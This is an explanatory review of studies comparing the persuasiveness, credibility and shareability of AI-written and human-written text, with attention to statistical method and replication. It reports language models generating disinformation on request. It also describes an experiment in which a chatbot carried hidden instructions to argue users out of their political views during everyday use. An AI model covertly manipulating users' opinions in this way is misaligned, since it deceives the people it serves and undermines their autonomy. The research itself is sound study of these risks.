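# Is AI-written text more persuasive than human-written text? Replication and robustness of the evidence

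## What the claim says and how experiments test it

Research on AI persuasion measures how much text from a large language model (LLM) changes what people believe, intend or do. An LLM is an AI system that learns from text and can write messages or hold conversations. Many of the experiments give people the same task as the LLM, so that researchers can compare the two. Topics include gun control, vaccination, smoking and charitable giving. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run in late 2022 with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced. The newest experiments use models from 2026.

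An experiment can't confirm or refute the claim that AI text is more persuasive than human text until the claim specifies which AI, humans, format, outcome and audience it covers. Seemingly contradictory results can therefore both be true. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies and found almost no average difference between LLMs and people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models beat every group of people recruited for the study, including champion debaters.

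### What the sentence leaves out

An LLM's persuasiveness depends on the model and its instructions. The studies that Hölbling and colleagues pooled used models from GPT-3 to Claude Sonnet 3.7. Hackenburg and colleagues also used later models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. For their experiments on opinions, they instructed every model to persuade by supplying information, because earlier work had found that strategy the most effective. These conditions differ from those of someone typing a one-line request into an old chatbot. Bai and colleagues also tested messages that a person had picked from sets of five LLM drafts, and whether those count as AI text depends on how the term is defined.

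Text that an AI wrote is also different from text that readers believe an AI wrote. Chang, Cai and Zhao (2025), in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, distinguish three kinds of experiment: some show AI and human messages without naming the source, some name the true source, and some label the same message as AI-written or human-written, regardless of who wrote it. In their own experiment, ChatGPT 3.5 wrote every message, but the researchers told some of the smokers that human experts had written theirs. Smokers rated the supposed experts as more credible, but the label changed no other outcome. The experiment included no human-written text, so it cannot show how AI text compares with human text.

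The size of the AI advantage also depends on the human comparator, meaning the people or human-written texts against which a study measures the AI. On a 100-point scale of agreement, Hackenburg and colleagues measured an AI advantage of 8.2 points over randomly recruited survey workers and 4.6 points over elite debaters, a reduction of almost half.

Format matters because a participant can reply in a conversation but not to a single message, which is one fixed text. Bai and colleagues used messages of fewer than 200 words. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasive conversations about policy lasted a median of 14 minutes, long enough for the persuader (the person or AI system trying to change someone's mind) to answer objections from the persuadee (the participant being persuaded).

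"Persuasive" can refer to several outcomes, and researchers have used most of them. Credibility is how accurate, believable or trustworthy a reader judges a text to be. Perceived message effectiveness is a reader's rating of how persuasive a message seems. Attitude change is the shift in a participant's stated opinion, measured against a control group. Other outcomes are intentions and actual behaviour, such as signing a petition or giving money. These outcomes do not always change together. Bai and colleagues point out that readers can come to like a message more without changing their opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 experimental conditions and found no correlation between how much a condition changed attitudes and how much it changed behaviour. Supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing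 attitudes and the worst for changing behaviour.

Most studies recruit from the same few online panels, but people within those panels react differently depending on their initial views. Hackenburg and colleagues found an AI advantage of 8.7 points among people who began fairly hostile to the policy and 3.7 points among those who began fairly favourable, perhaps partly because people who already agree have less room to increase their support. By contrast, Bai and colleagues found that their LLM messages worked better on people who already supported the policy, while the effect of the human-written messages did not depend on prior support.

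### Persuasive compared with what

Even with all five things fixed, people use the sentence to make three different claims. They may mean that AI text persuades compared with no persuasive message at all, that it persuades as well as human text, or that it persuades better. One of the experiments by Bai and colleagues, on a public smoking ban, gives numbers for all three. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants who read an LLM's message ended up 3.62 points more supportive than participants who read something irrelevant. For messages by ordinary people, the difference was 3.36 points. The LLM's advantage over people was therefore 0.26 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.60 to 2.12.

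A confidence interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. The interval for the difference between the LLM and the irrelevant message ran from 1.92 to 5.32, well above zero, so the LLM did persuade. The interval for the difference between the LLM and people includes zero, so the experiment doesn't support the claim that the LLM is more persuasive than people.

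To show that AI-written text persuades as well as human-written text, a researcher has to rule out differences large enough to matter. Failing to find a significant difference is not enough, because a very small study will usually find none whether or not one exists. The usual tool is the equivalence test. *Evaluation of replication success* (van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás, 2026) describes it for comparing an original study with its repeat, but the same logic applies here. The researcher picks a margin before seeing the data, then tests the hypothesis that the true difference is at least that far above zero and the hypothesis that it is at least that far below. If the data reject both, the two kinds of text are equally persuasive to within the margin. An interval from −1.60 to 2.12 would support equality to within 3 points, but not to within 1 point. Bai and colleagues instead used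 a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Theirs favoured no difference by about 25 to 1 over the alternative that the calculation assumed.

### The standard experiment

Most experiments on attitude change follow a similar procedure. Researchers recruit participants through a company such as Prolific, which keeps a large pool of people who take part in studies for pay. Hackenburg and colleagues paid the people being persuaded about £12 an hour. Each participant first rates a policy from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns the participant to an AI, human or control condition. The participant reads the message or holds the conversation, then rates the policy again. The researchers compare the groups' average ratings, usually with a regression that predicts the second rating from the first rating and the assigned condition.

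Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and every other trait, including those nobody thought to measure, so a later difference between them comes either from what they read or from chance. The confidence interval accounts for chance. Random assignment protects less well if people drop out of one group more than another. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 3.5% and 5% of their matched persuadees before the final measurement, and in two of their four experiments the losses differed by condition. They recalculated the AI advantage under pessimistic assumptions about who had left, and it stayed above zero.

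The control condition can be passive, where participants do nothing between the two ratings, or active, where they do something similar to the other groups but without the persuasive content. Bai and colleagues gave their control group a text on an irrelevant subject such as the history of skiing, Chang and colleagues used an essay on how tobacco grows, and Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat with ChatGPT about a neutral topic. An active control is better because it accounts for the time spent, the pleasantness of a chat and the effect of answering the same question twice. The choice of control matters a great deal for the claim that AI persuades at all, but it hardly matters for the comparison of AI with people, because the control average cancels out when one effect is subtracted from the other. The difference between 3.62 and 3.36 is 0.26 whatever the control group did.

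In a between-subjects design, which Bai and colleagues used, each participant sees one condition, and the researchers compare different people. In a within-subjects design, each participant goes through several conditions and serves as their own comparison. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) used this second design. Nearly 8,000 readers each read five paragraphs (two by people, two by AI and one on an unrelated subject such as lighthouses), and the researchers measured each reader's stance before and after every paragraph. This design removes differences between people from the comparison, which gives more precision for the same number of participants. However, an early paragraph can affect how people respond to a later one. To limit this, the researchers randomised the order and used a new proposition for each paragraph.

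Researchers preregister a study by filing a dated public plan before they collect data. The plan states what they will measure, whom they will exclude and which comparison will count as the main result. Without one, a team that measured credibility, attitudes and intentions could report whichever result favoured AI, perhaps without realising it had chosen. In *Replicability, Robustness, and Reproducibility in Psychological Science*, Nosek, Hardwicke and colleagues (2022) describe an exercise in which 29 teams analysed the same data to answer the same question and reached substantially different results. A registered plan removes that freedom for one study, but it doesn't improve the design, and a team can still preregister a weak human comparator.

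### From points to an effect size

Points on a 0 to 100 scale mean little to someone whose own study used a five-point scale or a yes-or-no question, and the studies that Hölbling and colleagues collected used all of these. Researchers therefore divide the difference between two groups by the spread of individual scores. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the formula for two separate groups, known as Cohen's *d*:

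*d* = (average of AI group − average of human group) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The standard deviation is a measure of how far individuals typically lie from their group's average, and "pooled" means combined across the two groups. Small samples exaggerate *d* slightly, so a correction gives Hedges' *g*, where *N* is the total number of participants:

*g* = *d* × (1 − 3 ÷ (4*N* − 9))

Suppose that after reading, the AI group averages 60 and the human group 55, with a standard deviation of 25. Then *d* is 5 ÷ 25, or 0.20. The correction lowers this to 0.19 if each group has 10 people, but with 500 in each it still rounds to 0.20.

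An effect size of 0.20 is easier to picture as a probability. If one person is picked at random from each group, the chance that the person from the AI group has the higher score is Φ(*d* ÷ √2), where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. Here that is Φ(0.141), or about 56%, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. The two groups' curves overlap by about 92%. The 56% does not mean that the AI persuaded 56% of its readers. The calculation also assumes bell-shaped scores with equal spread in both groups, and Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026), in *Not normal*, found in simulations that it can be very inaccurate when scores are lopsided or one group varies more. Opinions on a contested policy often cluster at the ends of the scale, so the 56% is only a rough guide.

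Researchers commonly call a standardized effect of 0.2 "small", 0.5 "medium" and 0.8 "large". Lakens calls these labels arbitrary and recommends comparing an effect with others in the same literature. A 5-point effect is respectable by that standard, since the LLM messages tested by Bai and colleagues moved opinion by about 2 to 4 points against a control text, which is easier to beat than a human writer's message.

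The same example shows why researchers measure opinion beforehand. With 500 people per group and only the final ratings, the 95% confidence interval around the 5-point advantage runs from about 1.9 to 8.1. With 100 per group it runs from −1.9 to 11.9, so researchers could not tell which side was ahead. People's first and second ratings are usually closely correlated. If the correlation is 0.9, individual changes have a standard deviation of only about 11, and analyzing those changes with 500 people per group narrows the interval to roughly 3.6 to 6.4.

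For the same data, dividing the 5 points by 11 instead of 25 gives an effect size of 0.45 instead of 0.20. Anyone comparing effect sizes across studies therefore needs to check which divisor each study used.

### Whether a result holds up

A single experiment can mislead by chance, so researchers usually try to replicate it, which means testing the finding again with new data. *Direct* replication follows the original method as closely as possible. *Conceptual* replication tests the same idea by another method, such as using a conversation instead of a single message. *Kinds of Replication* sets out the case for conceptual replication, whose supporters hold that an idea is better supported when it holds up in several different set-ups than when it holds up repeatedly in the same one.

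Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, object that many conceptual replications cannot fail, because researchers count an agreeing result as support but blame the changed method for a disagreeing one. They call a study a replication only if either outcome would change confidence in the original claim. Otherwise, it tests how widely the claim applies. This distinction matters more than usual in AI persuasion because the technology changes so quickly. An advantage for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026 does not refute a tie for GPT-3 in 2022, because the two results concern different models.

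Both kinds of replication are worth doing. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, repeated work from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, before researchers were studying LLM persuasion. About half of the papers replicated, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the originals to 0.10 in the repeats.

A finding is robust if it survives changes in analysis, materials, sample or measure. Nosek and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a new analysis of the same data. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) tested robustness in this narrower sense. They gave the data from 100 published studies to independent analysts, at least five per study. Of the reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, but only 34% came within 0.05 of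 the original effect size. In the worked example, 0.05 is 1.25 points out of 5. The direction of a published AI advantage therefore deserves more trust than its exact size.

A finding can pass all of these tests and still be weak evidence about daily life if every study that confirms it shares the same artificial conditions. Ecological validity is how closely a study's conditions match those in which people ordinarily encounter persuasion. The standard experiment pays people to attend to a political argument they might otherwise have scrolled past. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, point out that such designs measure how persuasive a chatbot is once a persuasive conversation takes place. They gave participants a chatbot for everyday use, with hidden instructions to argue against each participant's view of universal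 basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Over eight weeks, 40% of these participants had no conversation in which the subject came up.

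## Credibility: whether readers believe AI-written text more

Many early experiments on AI-written text tested whether readers found it credible, because belief is easier to measure than a change of opinion. But credibility ratings are weak evidence of persuasion. A reader can believe every fact in a news report about migrants at a border without changing their opinion of immigration policy, or distrust an argument's author but change position after thinking the argument through and finding it sound. Credibility still matters when the danger is that readers will believe false facts, such as a wrong polling date or an invented vaccine side effect.

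### News stories from GPT-2

Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, tested three sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They gave each model the first one or two sentences of a New York Times article about the US seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had it write the rest. They recruited about 500 people for each model size, and each person read one story and rated it on a four-point scale from "very credible" to "not at all credible". Readers found the smallest model's stories much less credible than the Times article. They found the two larger models' stories about as credible as the original, and in one case more credible.

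Two features of the design favoured GPT-2. Every AI story opened with sentences from the Times, so readers saw a professional journalist's work first. The researchers also discarded the weakest outputs, because they wanted to know what a propagandist with time to choose could achieve. According to the appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate*, they screened for bad grammar, factual errors and digressions. Some of the remaining stories still contained glaring mistakes. One explained "DPRK", the official abbreviation for North Korea, as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Another, from the largest model, gave the wrong name for the seized ship. The high ratings therefore show that the stories looked like news to people who had no reason to check them.

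The researchers also compared the three model sizes across 300 outputs. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, give average scores on a credibility index of 6.65 for the smallest model, 6.72 for the middle one and 6.93 for the largest. The largest model was about four times the size of the smallest, so the extra size added little credibility.

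Another experiment by Kreps and colleagues measured opinion as well as credibility. It gave 1,506 people a story about migrants heading for the US border, either an original from the Huffington Post, the Associated Press or Fox News, or a GPT-2 version of one. Two people had ranked 20 GPT-2 outputs by quality, and the researchers used the best. Partisans rated the original story from their own side as the most credible, even though no outlet's name appeared on it. None of the stories, including those by journalists, changed anyone's views on immigration, so the experiment gives no reason to think GPT-2's stories were less persuasive than the journalists'. Neither kind of story contained much argument for changing immigration policy.

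### The "disinforms us better" headline

A later experiment had far more influence on the public debate. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, recruited people through Facebook advertisements in late 2022 and analysed 697 complete responses. Each person marked 11 tweets as accurate or as misinformation, with one tweet on each of 11 topics such as vaccine safety, climate change and the flat Earth. The tweets came from a pool of 220. GPT-3 wrote 55 true and 55 false ones, and real Twitter users wrote the same number of each.

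Spitale and colleagues found that people recognised human-written false tweets as false 92% of the time and GPT-3's false tweets 89% of the time. GPT-3's false tweets therefore fooled readers in about 11 of every 100 judgements, compared with about 8 for the human-written ones. This is a relative increase of over a third, but an absolute difference of about three percentage points. The researchers call the effect small.

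The *p*-value for this difference is 0.0032, which makes it unlikely that the researchers happened to recruit unusual people. It does less to rule out an unusual set of tweets. The pool had only 55 false tweets from GPT-3, so two that fooled nearly everyone would be enough to produce the whole three-point gap. Spitale and colleagues got comparable results when they calculated the scores by topic and type of tweet, but they used the same 220 tweets, so a new set would be a better test.

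How Spitale and colleagues chose the tweets also matters. GPT-3 produced disinformation for 80 of 102 requests, and they used only tweets from those 80. Two authors then checked every tweet and kept only those they agreed were clearly true or clearly false. The human tweets came from a search of Twitter, so "humans" in the paper's title means ordinary users who posted about the topic. As a next step, Spitale and colleagues suggest a comparison with tweets from public health institutions. For disinformation, the equivalent would be tweets from people who spread it for a living.

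The difference is much larger for true tweets. Readers recognised GPT-3's true tweets as true 84% of the time and human ones 72% of the time. They also took less time, about 21 seconds for a true tweet from GPT-3 and 29 seconds for a human one of similar length. Spitale and colleagues think GPT-3's text may have been easier to read.

Readers were more likely to call a tweet accurate if GPT-3 wrote it, whether it was true or false. They were also better at telling true from false among GPT-3's tweets than among human ones. They accepted 84% of GPT-3's true tweets and 11% of its false ones, a difference of 73 points, compared with 64 points for the human tweets. Across all tweets, they judged 87% of GPT-3's correctly and 82% of the human ones, so someone who read an equal mix of true and false tweets would have made fewer mistakes with GPT-3's. The results therefore support the "informs us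 better" half of the title much more strongly than the "disinforms" half.

A propagandist would not post an equal mix, and Spitale and colleagues argue that even small differences add up over very large numbers of posts. Their argument is reasonable if the three-point gap holds for other tweets, topics and readers, but a single experiment cannot establish that.

IBME, the Zurich institute behind the study, counted more than 300 news sources in 39 countries that quoted it. Writers citing the study have sometimes changed its meaning. In the introduction to their review, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) write that the AI disinformation was more persuasive than the human disinformation, although Spitale and colleagues had only asked whether tweets were accurate. Later in the review, they describe the result correctly and warn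 that it doesn't show that AI is more persuasive across health topics.

Other comparisons of credibility have had conflicting results. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Zellers and colleagues in which readers trusted AI-written disinformation more than human-written disinformation. They also cite one by Bashardoust and colleagues in which readers judged AI-written fake news to be less accurate than human-written fake news. PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* describes a survey experiment with 880 Americans that found no significant difference.

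Williams and colleagues also ran their own experiments with 2,340 people and 13 models, but they tested whether election disinformation could pass as human-written. For almost every model released since 2022, people failed to spot the AI text more than half the time. Two models passed as human more often than the human writers did. Passing as human removes one reason for suspicion, but a reader can still think a human author is lying. The newest of the 13 models was Llama 3, from April 2024, so the results don't show how believable text from late-2026 models is.

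### Ratings of how persuasive a message seems

In *Working with AI to persuade*, Karinshak, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked readers how persuasive they found COVID-19 vaccination appeals from GPT-3 and from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Of the 92 messages GPT-3 produced from three kinds of prompt, only 22 were accurate, relevant and recognisably persuasive without editing. The researchers picked ten that were meant to represent the AI's best work and compared them with ten CDC messages, which they assumed to be of professional quality and did not screen.

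Each of 852 people then read one message, with no author named. They rated its perceived effectiveness by marking on a five-point scale how much they agreed with four statements, such as "This message made me stop and think". They also rated the strength of the argument and reported their own attitude to vaccination.

Karinshak and colleagues report that GPT-3's messages did significantly better than the CDC's on all three measures. Most of the lead came from unvaccinated readers, who rated GPT-3's messages 2.98 for effectiveness and the CDC's 2.73. Vaccinated readers rated them 3.77 and 3.73, respectively. Averaged over everyone, GPT-3 led by less than 0.1 points. The published averages and standard deviations imply that a plain comparison of all GPT-3 readers with all CDC readers would not be statistically significant on any of the three measures. The significant results match a calculation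 that gives vaccinated and unvaccinated people equal weight, although about twice as many were vaccinated. Taking vaccination into account is reasonable, but a finding that depends on how analysts do so is not very robust.

The result repeated in a second experiment. Readers who saw no author's name rated GPT-3's messages 3.61 and the CDC's 3.42, and this time a plain comparison was significant. But the researchers reused the same 20 messages with small edits. The second result therefore makes it more likely that people prefer those ten GPT-3 messages to those ten CDC messages. It doesn't show that they would prefer GPT-3's messages in a new set.

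Even a large lead in perceived effectiveness would be weak evidence that a message changes minds. People who already agree with a message tend to rate it highly, so ratings can correlate with attitudes even if no message persuades anyone. That correlation is the usual defence of the measure. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 after correcting for measurement error.

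Vaccinated readers rated the CDC messages as more effective than unvaccinated readers did (3.73 against 2.73). They also had a much more favourable attitude to vaccination (3.46 against −0.39 on a nine-point scale). Readers' ratings and attitudes were therefore correlated, but most of the difference in attitude must have existed before anyone read the messages. A health agency choosing between two messages needs to know whether the one with the higher average rating also changes more minds. Testing this requires many messages, each with both a rating and a measured effect on opinion.

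*Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* provides some evidence on the other side. It analysed two sets of data on messages that use fear, from 202 and 204 people, and found that the data fitted better with perceived effectiveness leading to persuasion than with the reverse. However, both were measured at a single point in time, which makes it hard to establish which came first.

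Asking people to compare messages directly doesn't solve the problem. In *Working with Large Language Models to Enhance Messaging Effectiveness for Vaccine Confidence*, Gullison and Fu (2025) showed people pairs of vaccine messages, an original and a version rewritten with ChatGPT's help, and asked which was more persuasive. This method doesn't measure the size of the difference, since someone who finds one message slightly better counts as much as someone who finds it far better. People could also choose the same message every time without it changing anyone's opinion.

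Karinshak and colleagues' attitude question is better evidence, because they assigned the messages at random. Among unvaccinated readers, the average attitude was much higher after a GPT-3 message (0.50) than after a CDC message (−0.39). But the experiment had no group that read something irrelevant, so it can't show whether GPT-3's messages improved attitudes or the CDC's made them worse.

### Who wrote the text and who readers think wrote it

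In most of these experiments, the researchers did not tell readers who wrote the text, and readers tended to assume it was a person. Spitale and colleagues also asked participants to guess whether a person or an AI wrote each tweet. Participants attributed 63% of both the human tweets and GPT-3's tweets to a person.

Comparing unlabelled texts measures the effect of the writing, while comparing the same text under different names measures the effect of readers' opinion of the author. Comparing truthfully labelled texts measures both effects together. The second experiment by Karinshak and colleagues allows all three comparisons. Its 1,496 participants read a message by GPT-3 or the CDC, which was either unlabelled or attributed to the CDC, a doctor or AI. The table gives the average perceived effectiveness out of five.

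| Label shown | Text by the CDC | Text by GPT-3 | GPT-3's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.42 | 3.61 | +0.19 |
| Doctor | 3.45 | 3.47 | +0.02 |
| CDC | 3.59 | 3.50 | −0.09 |
| AI | 3.45 | 3.28 | −0.17 |

Without labels, GPT-3's messages score 0.19 higher than the CDC's. With truthful labels, they score 0.31 lower, at 3.28 against 3.59. The messages and the question are the same in both cases, so the ranking depends on whether readers know who wrote each message. A summary of which messages people preferred is incomplete unless it includes whether they were labeled.

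Karinshak and colleagues conclude that people rated GPT-3's messages higher except when they were labeled as coming from AI. The table doesn't really support that for perceived effectiveness, because GPT-3's lead also disappears when the messages are labeled as coming from a doctor or the CDC. Each of the eight groups had only about 190 people, so differences of less than roughly 0.2 could easily be due to chance. The researchers also removed 120 people who failed to name the source correctly, which may have made the groups less comparable.

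Trust in the sources differed much more than ratings of the messages did. On a five-point scale, people rated their trust in doctors at 3.98, the CDC at 3.77 and AI at 3.10. Yet attitudes to vaccination were similar whichever source was on the label.

Labels have a clearer effect on headlines. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling a headline AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline false. Readers seemed to assume that "AI-generated" meant no human had been involved.

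The effect of a warning also depends on what the reader already thinks of the text. In the immigration experiment, Kreps and colleagues added a disclaimer to some of the GPT-2 stories. It made Democrats find the Huffington Post version less credible but didn't change how they saw the Fox News version, which they already doubted. Republicans were more willing to accept the disclaimer on the Huffington Post version, which went against their politics.

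In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, others were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far opinions moved or how accurate people thought the messages were.

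That last result seems to conflict with Altay and Gilardi's, most likely because the studies used different kinds of text. A headline makes a claim without supporting it, so readers have little besides the source to judge it by, whereas a policy message gives reasons they can weigh for themselves. The wording of the label may also have mattered, since "expert AI model" sounds more reassuring than "AI-generated".

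Gallegos and colleagues could still have missed a small effect of labeling. If a label removed a tenth of the 9.74 points, opinions would differ by only about one point, and an experiment with 1,601 people in three groups would probably not detect that. Their result is good evidence that a label doesn't cancel most of a message's effect.

The smoking experiment by Chang and colleagues, in which the label affected only the credibility of the source, has a different weakness. The 480 smokers saw the source in large bold type on a separate screen before the message, so the label was hard to miss. But the messages did not significantly increase intentions to quit compared with the control essay, so there was little effect for the label to reduce. The result for awareness of the health risks is more informative, because the messages did increase awareness and that effect did not depend on the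 label.

### How trust can fall while persuasion stays the same

Trust in an author matters most when readers have to take the author's word for something. They have to do this when they read that a drug caused 40 deaths in a trial, but they can judge for themselves whether a smoking ban would protect bar staff from other people's smoke. An "AI" label could therefore lower readers' trust in the source without making the argument much less persuasive.

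Attention probably matters too. Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, in *The Effects of Source Credibility*, note that most theories of persuasion predict the source will have more influence when people are unable or unwilling to think about the message. If these theories are right, an AI label could matter more to someone scrolling on a phone than it did to the paid participants in these studies.

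The effect of an AI label on persuasion might also fade. In what psychologists call the "sleeper effect", a message from a distrusted source becomes more persuasive after some time has passed. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, a meta-analysis by Kumkale and Albarracín, found that this increase was larger when both the arguments and the reason for distrust had made a strong first impression, and among people who were more able or motivated to think about the message. An AI label is a reason for distrust of this kind. Even if it weakened a strong argument at first, some of the argument's effect could return later, and a study that measures opinion only once, straight after reading, would not detect that.

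It is also possible that believing an author is an AI has two opposing effects. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to a chatbot and others thought they were talking to another participant. An LLM wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue against the person's initial view. People who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more.

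Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with something that can't be persuaded. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less open to persuasion than people, and many thought its opinions were fixed in advance or weren't really opinions. If that is right, an AI label makes people trust the source less but also defend their own position less. The two effects could roughly cancel out, or either could outweigh the other, depending on the topic and the format.

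The evidence that people argue less when they believe they are talking to a chatbot is stronger than the evidence that arguing less is why they change their minds. Tomaino randomly varied whom people believed they were talking to, so that belief caused them to argue less and change their minds more. But how much they argued was not randomized. People who found the replies convincing may have had less to object to, so the lack of argument may have been partly a result of persuasion rather than its cause. The conversations were also about what time of day to exercise, a subject on which most people are happy to give way. They may be more willing to argue with a chatbot about abortion or gun control.

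Chang and colleagues also measured counterarguing by asking smokers whether they had disagreed with the message or looked for flaws in it. The label made no difference to their answers. A smoker reading a fixed text has no conversation partner to persuade, whether a person or an AI wrote it, so Tomaino's explanation would predict a difference in conversation but little or none in reading.

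## Sharing: whether people pass on AI-written text more

There is much less evidence on whether people pass on AI-written text than on whether it changes their opinions. Many randomised experiments have measured opinions before and after people read an LLM's message or talked to one. For sharing, a few surveys have asked people what they would pass on, and most studies of real platforms count likes and comments, or reposts of images and videos. Almost no randomised experiments have recorded people forwarding AI-written and human-written text.

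### What counts as sharing

The cheapest method is to survey people about whether they would share a text. Researchers can assign the texts at random, but participants risk nothing by saying yes, because their friends and colleagues won't see the post. Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Self-reported willingness to share political news articles in online surveys*, found that stated willingness correlates with actual sharing on Twitter. That makes survey answers useful for comparing one article with another, but the percentages may still be wrong. If 12% of people in a survey say they would share a story, the share who actually do so when they see it on their phones could be 1%.

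Researchers can also build a mock social media site and record what participants click, write or repost. This keeps the random assignment and measures what participants do instead of what they say they would do. But participants still know they are in a study, and their audience is a few strangers.

Counting reposts on a real platform measures the outcome that people worry about. But the platform's software determines who sees each post, so readers aren't assigned at random. A post with 1,000 reposts may have appealed to most of its readers, or the platform may have shown it to a very large number of people, most of whom ignored it.

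### GPT-4's false claims and human ones

Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024) studied this question directly in a preregistered survey experiment, *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*. They recruited 3,610 Americans, but only 1,185 finished the survey and passed its attention tests. They then excluded four people who were under 18 and anyone who admitted to answering at random or looking things up, which left 988.

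Each person read 20 false claims about COVID-19 in random order, without being told that the claims were false or that an AI had written any of them. Ten human-written claims, such as "The second booster has 8 strains of HIV," came from the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact and from an earlier study. The researchers generated the other ten by giving GPT-4 the prompt "Write an incorrect statement about COVID-19 and put it in quotation marks." One was "The coronavirus only spreads in cold weather or places with low humidity." People rated each claim's accuracy on a five-point scale and said whether they would share it on social media.

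People were willing to share 11.94% of GPT-4's claims and 11.59% of the human ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.69), even though they found GPT-4's claims less believable. They rated GPT-4's claims as accurate 36.3% of the time and the human claims 49.6% of the time, and GPT-4's average accuracy score was about 20% lower.

The correlation between a claim's accuracy rating and the decision to share it was therefore only 0.162. This is weak, even allowing for the limit on how high a correlation can go when nearly every answer about sharing is "no". People judged about half of the human claims accurate but would have shared fewer than one in eight, so they usually didn't want to share a claim even when they believed it. A credibility advantage, such as the three points that Spitale and colleagues found for GPT-3's false tweets, doesn't imply a similar advantage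 in sharing.

With 17,676 usable answers, the experiment would probably have detected a gap of one and a half percentage points between these two sets of claims. It is weaker evidence about AI and human text in general, because each set had only ten claims. If 20% of people had wanted to share one of the GPT-4 claims, instead of 12%, GPT-4's average would have risen by 0.8 points, more than twice the observed gap.

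The choice of claims also favoured the humans. Fact-checkers mostly check falsehoods that are already circulating, so many of the human claims had probably shown that they could spread. GPT-4 was not told to be convincing or interesting, and nobody picked its best claims from a larger set, as Kreps and colleagues did with GPT-2's output. Each claim was only about a sentence long, which left little room for good writing, so the experiment mostly compared the ideas behind the false claims.

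Labels can affect sharing, as they can credibility, but the size of the effect on sharing varies between studies. The label that Altay and Gilardi tested reduced willingness to share human-written headlines by 0.12 to 0.20 points. *The impact of text topic and assumed human vs. AI authorship* reports a much larger effect: people were more willing to submit a text if they thought a person, not ChatGPT, had written it (*d* = 0.57). But *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy* found no significant overall effect of labels on willingness to share. The wording of the question may explain some of the difference, since submitting a text sounds more like vouching for it than reposting a headline does.

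### Reactions on an imitation platform

*The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2025) recorded people's actions instead of their intentions. The study put 680 Americans into groups of five on a discussion site built for the experiment. Each group discussed three topics for ten minutes each: cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI, and the others had one of four AI tools: a chatbot, suggested replies, feedback on drafts, or suggestions for starting a conversation.

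All four tools made comments longer. With the chatbot, the average rose from about 19 words to 29. All four also led to more "dislike" reactions, although the suggested replies attracted more "love" reactions too. Participants in the chatbot and conversation-starter groups rated other participants' comments as less informative and lower in quality than participants in the groups without AI did.

The researchers assigned the groups at random, so the tools caused these differences. But the experiment tested access to a tool rather than AI-written text, and only 13% to 16% of comments in the chatbot groups overlapped directly with the chatbot's wording. The site also recorded reactions and replies but not forwarding, and a reader who dislikes a post can still pass it on to mock it.

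### AI-generated misinformation on X

Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, counted real reposts. They collected 82,076 misleading posts on X that had a helpful-rated Community Note between January 2023 and January 2025. These notes are corrections that X users write and other users rate. The researchers classed a post as AI-generated if an LLM, Gemma 3, labelled a note on it as referring to AI-generated content. By this measure, 6,024 posts (7.3%) were AI-generated. Three human coders checked 100 pairs of posts and agreed with the classification 92% of the time on average.

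The AI posts received 16.9% more reposts on average than the other misleading posts. After the researchers adjusted for topic, tone, type of media, followers, account age and several other differences, the figure was 15.9%.

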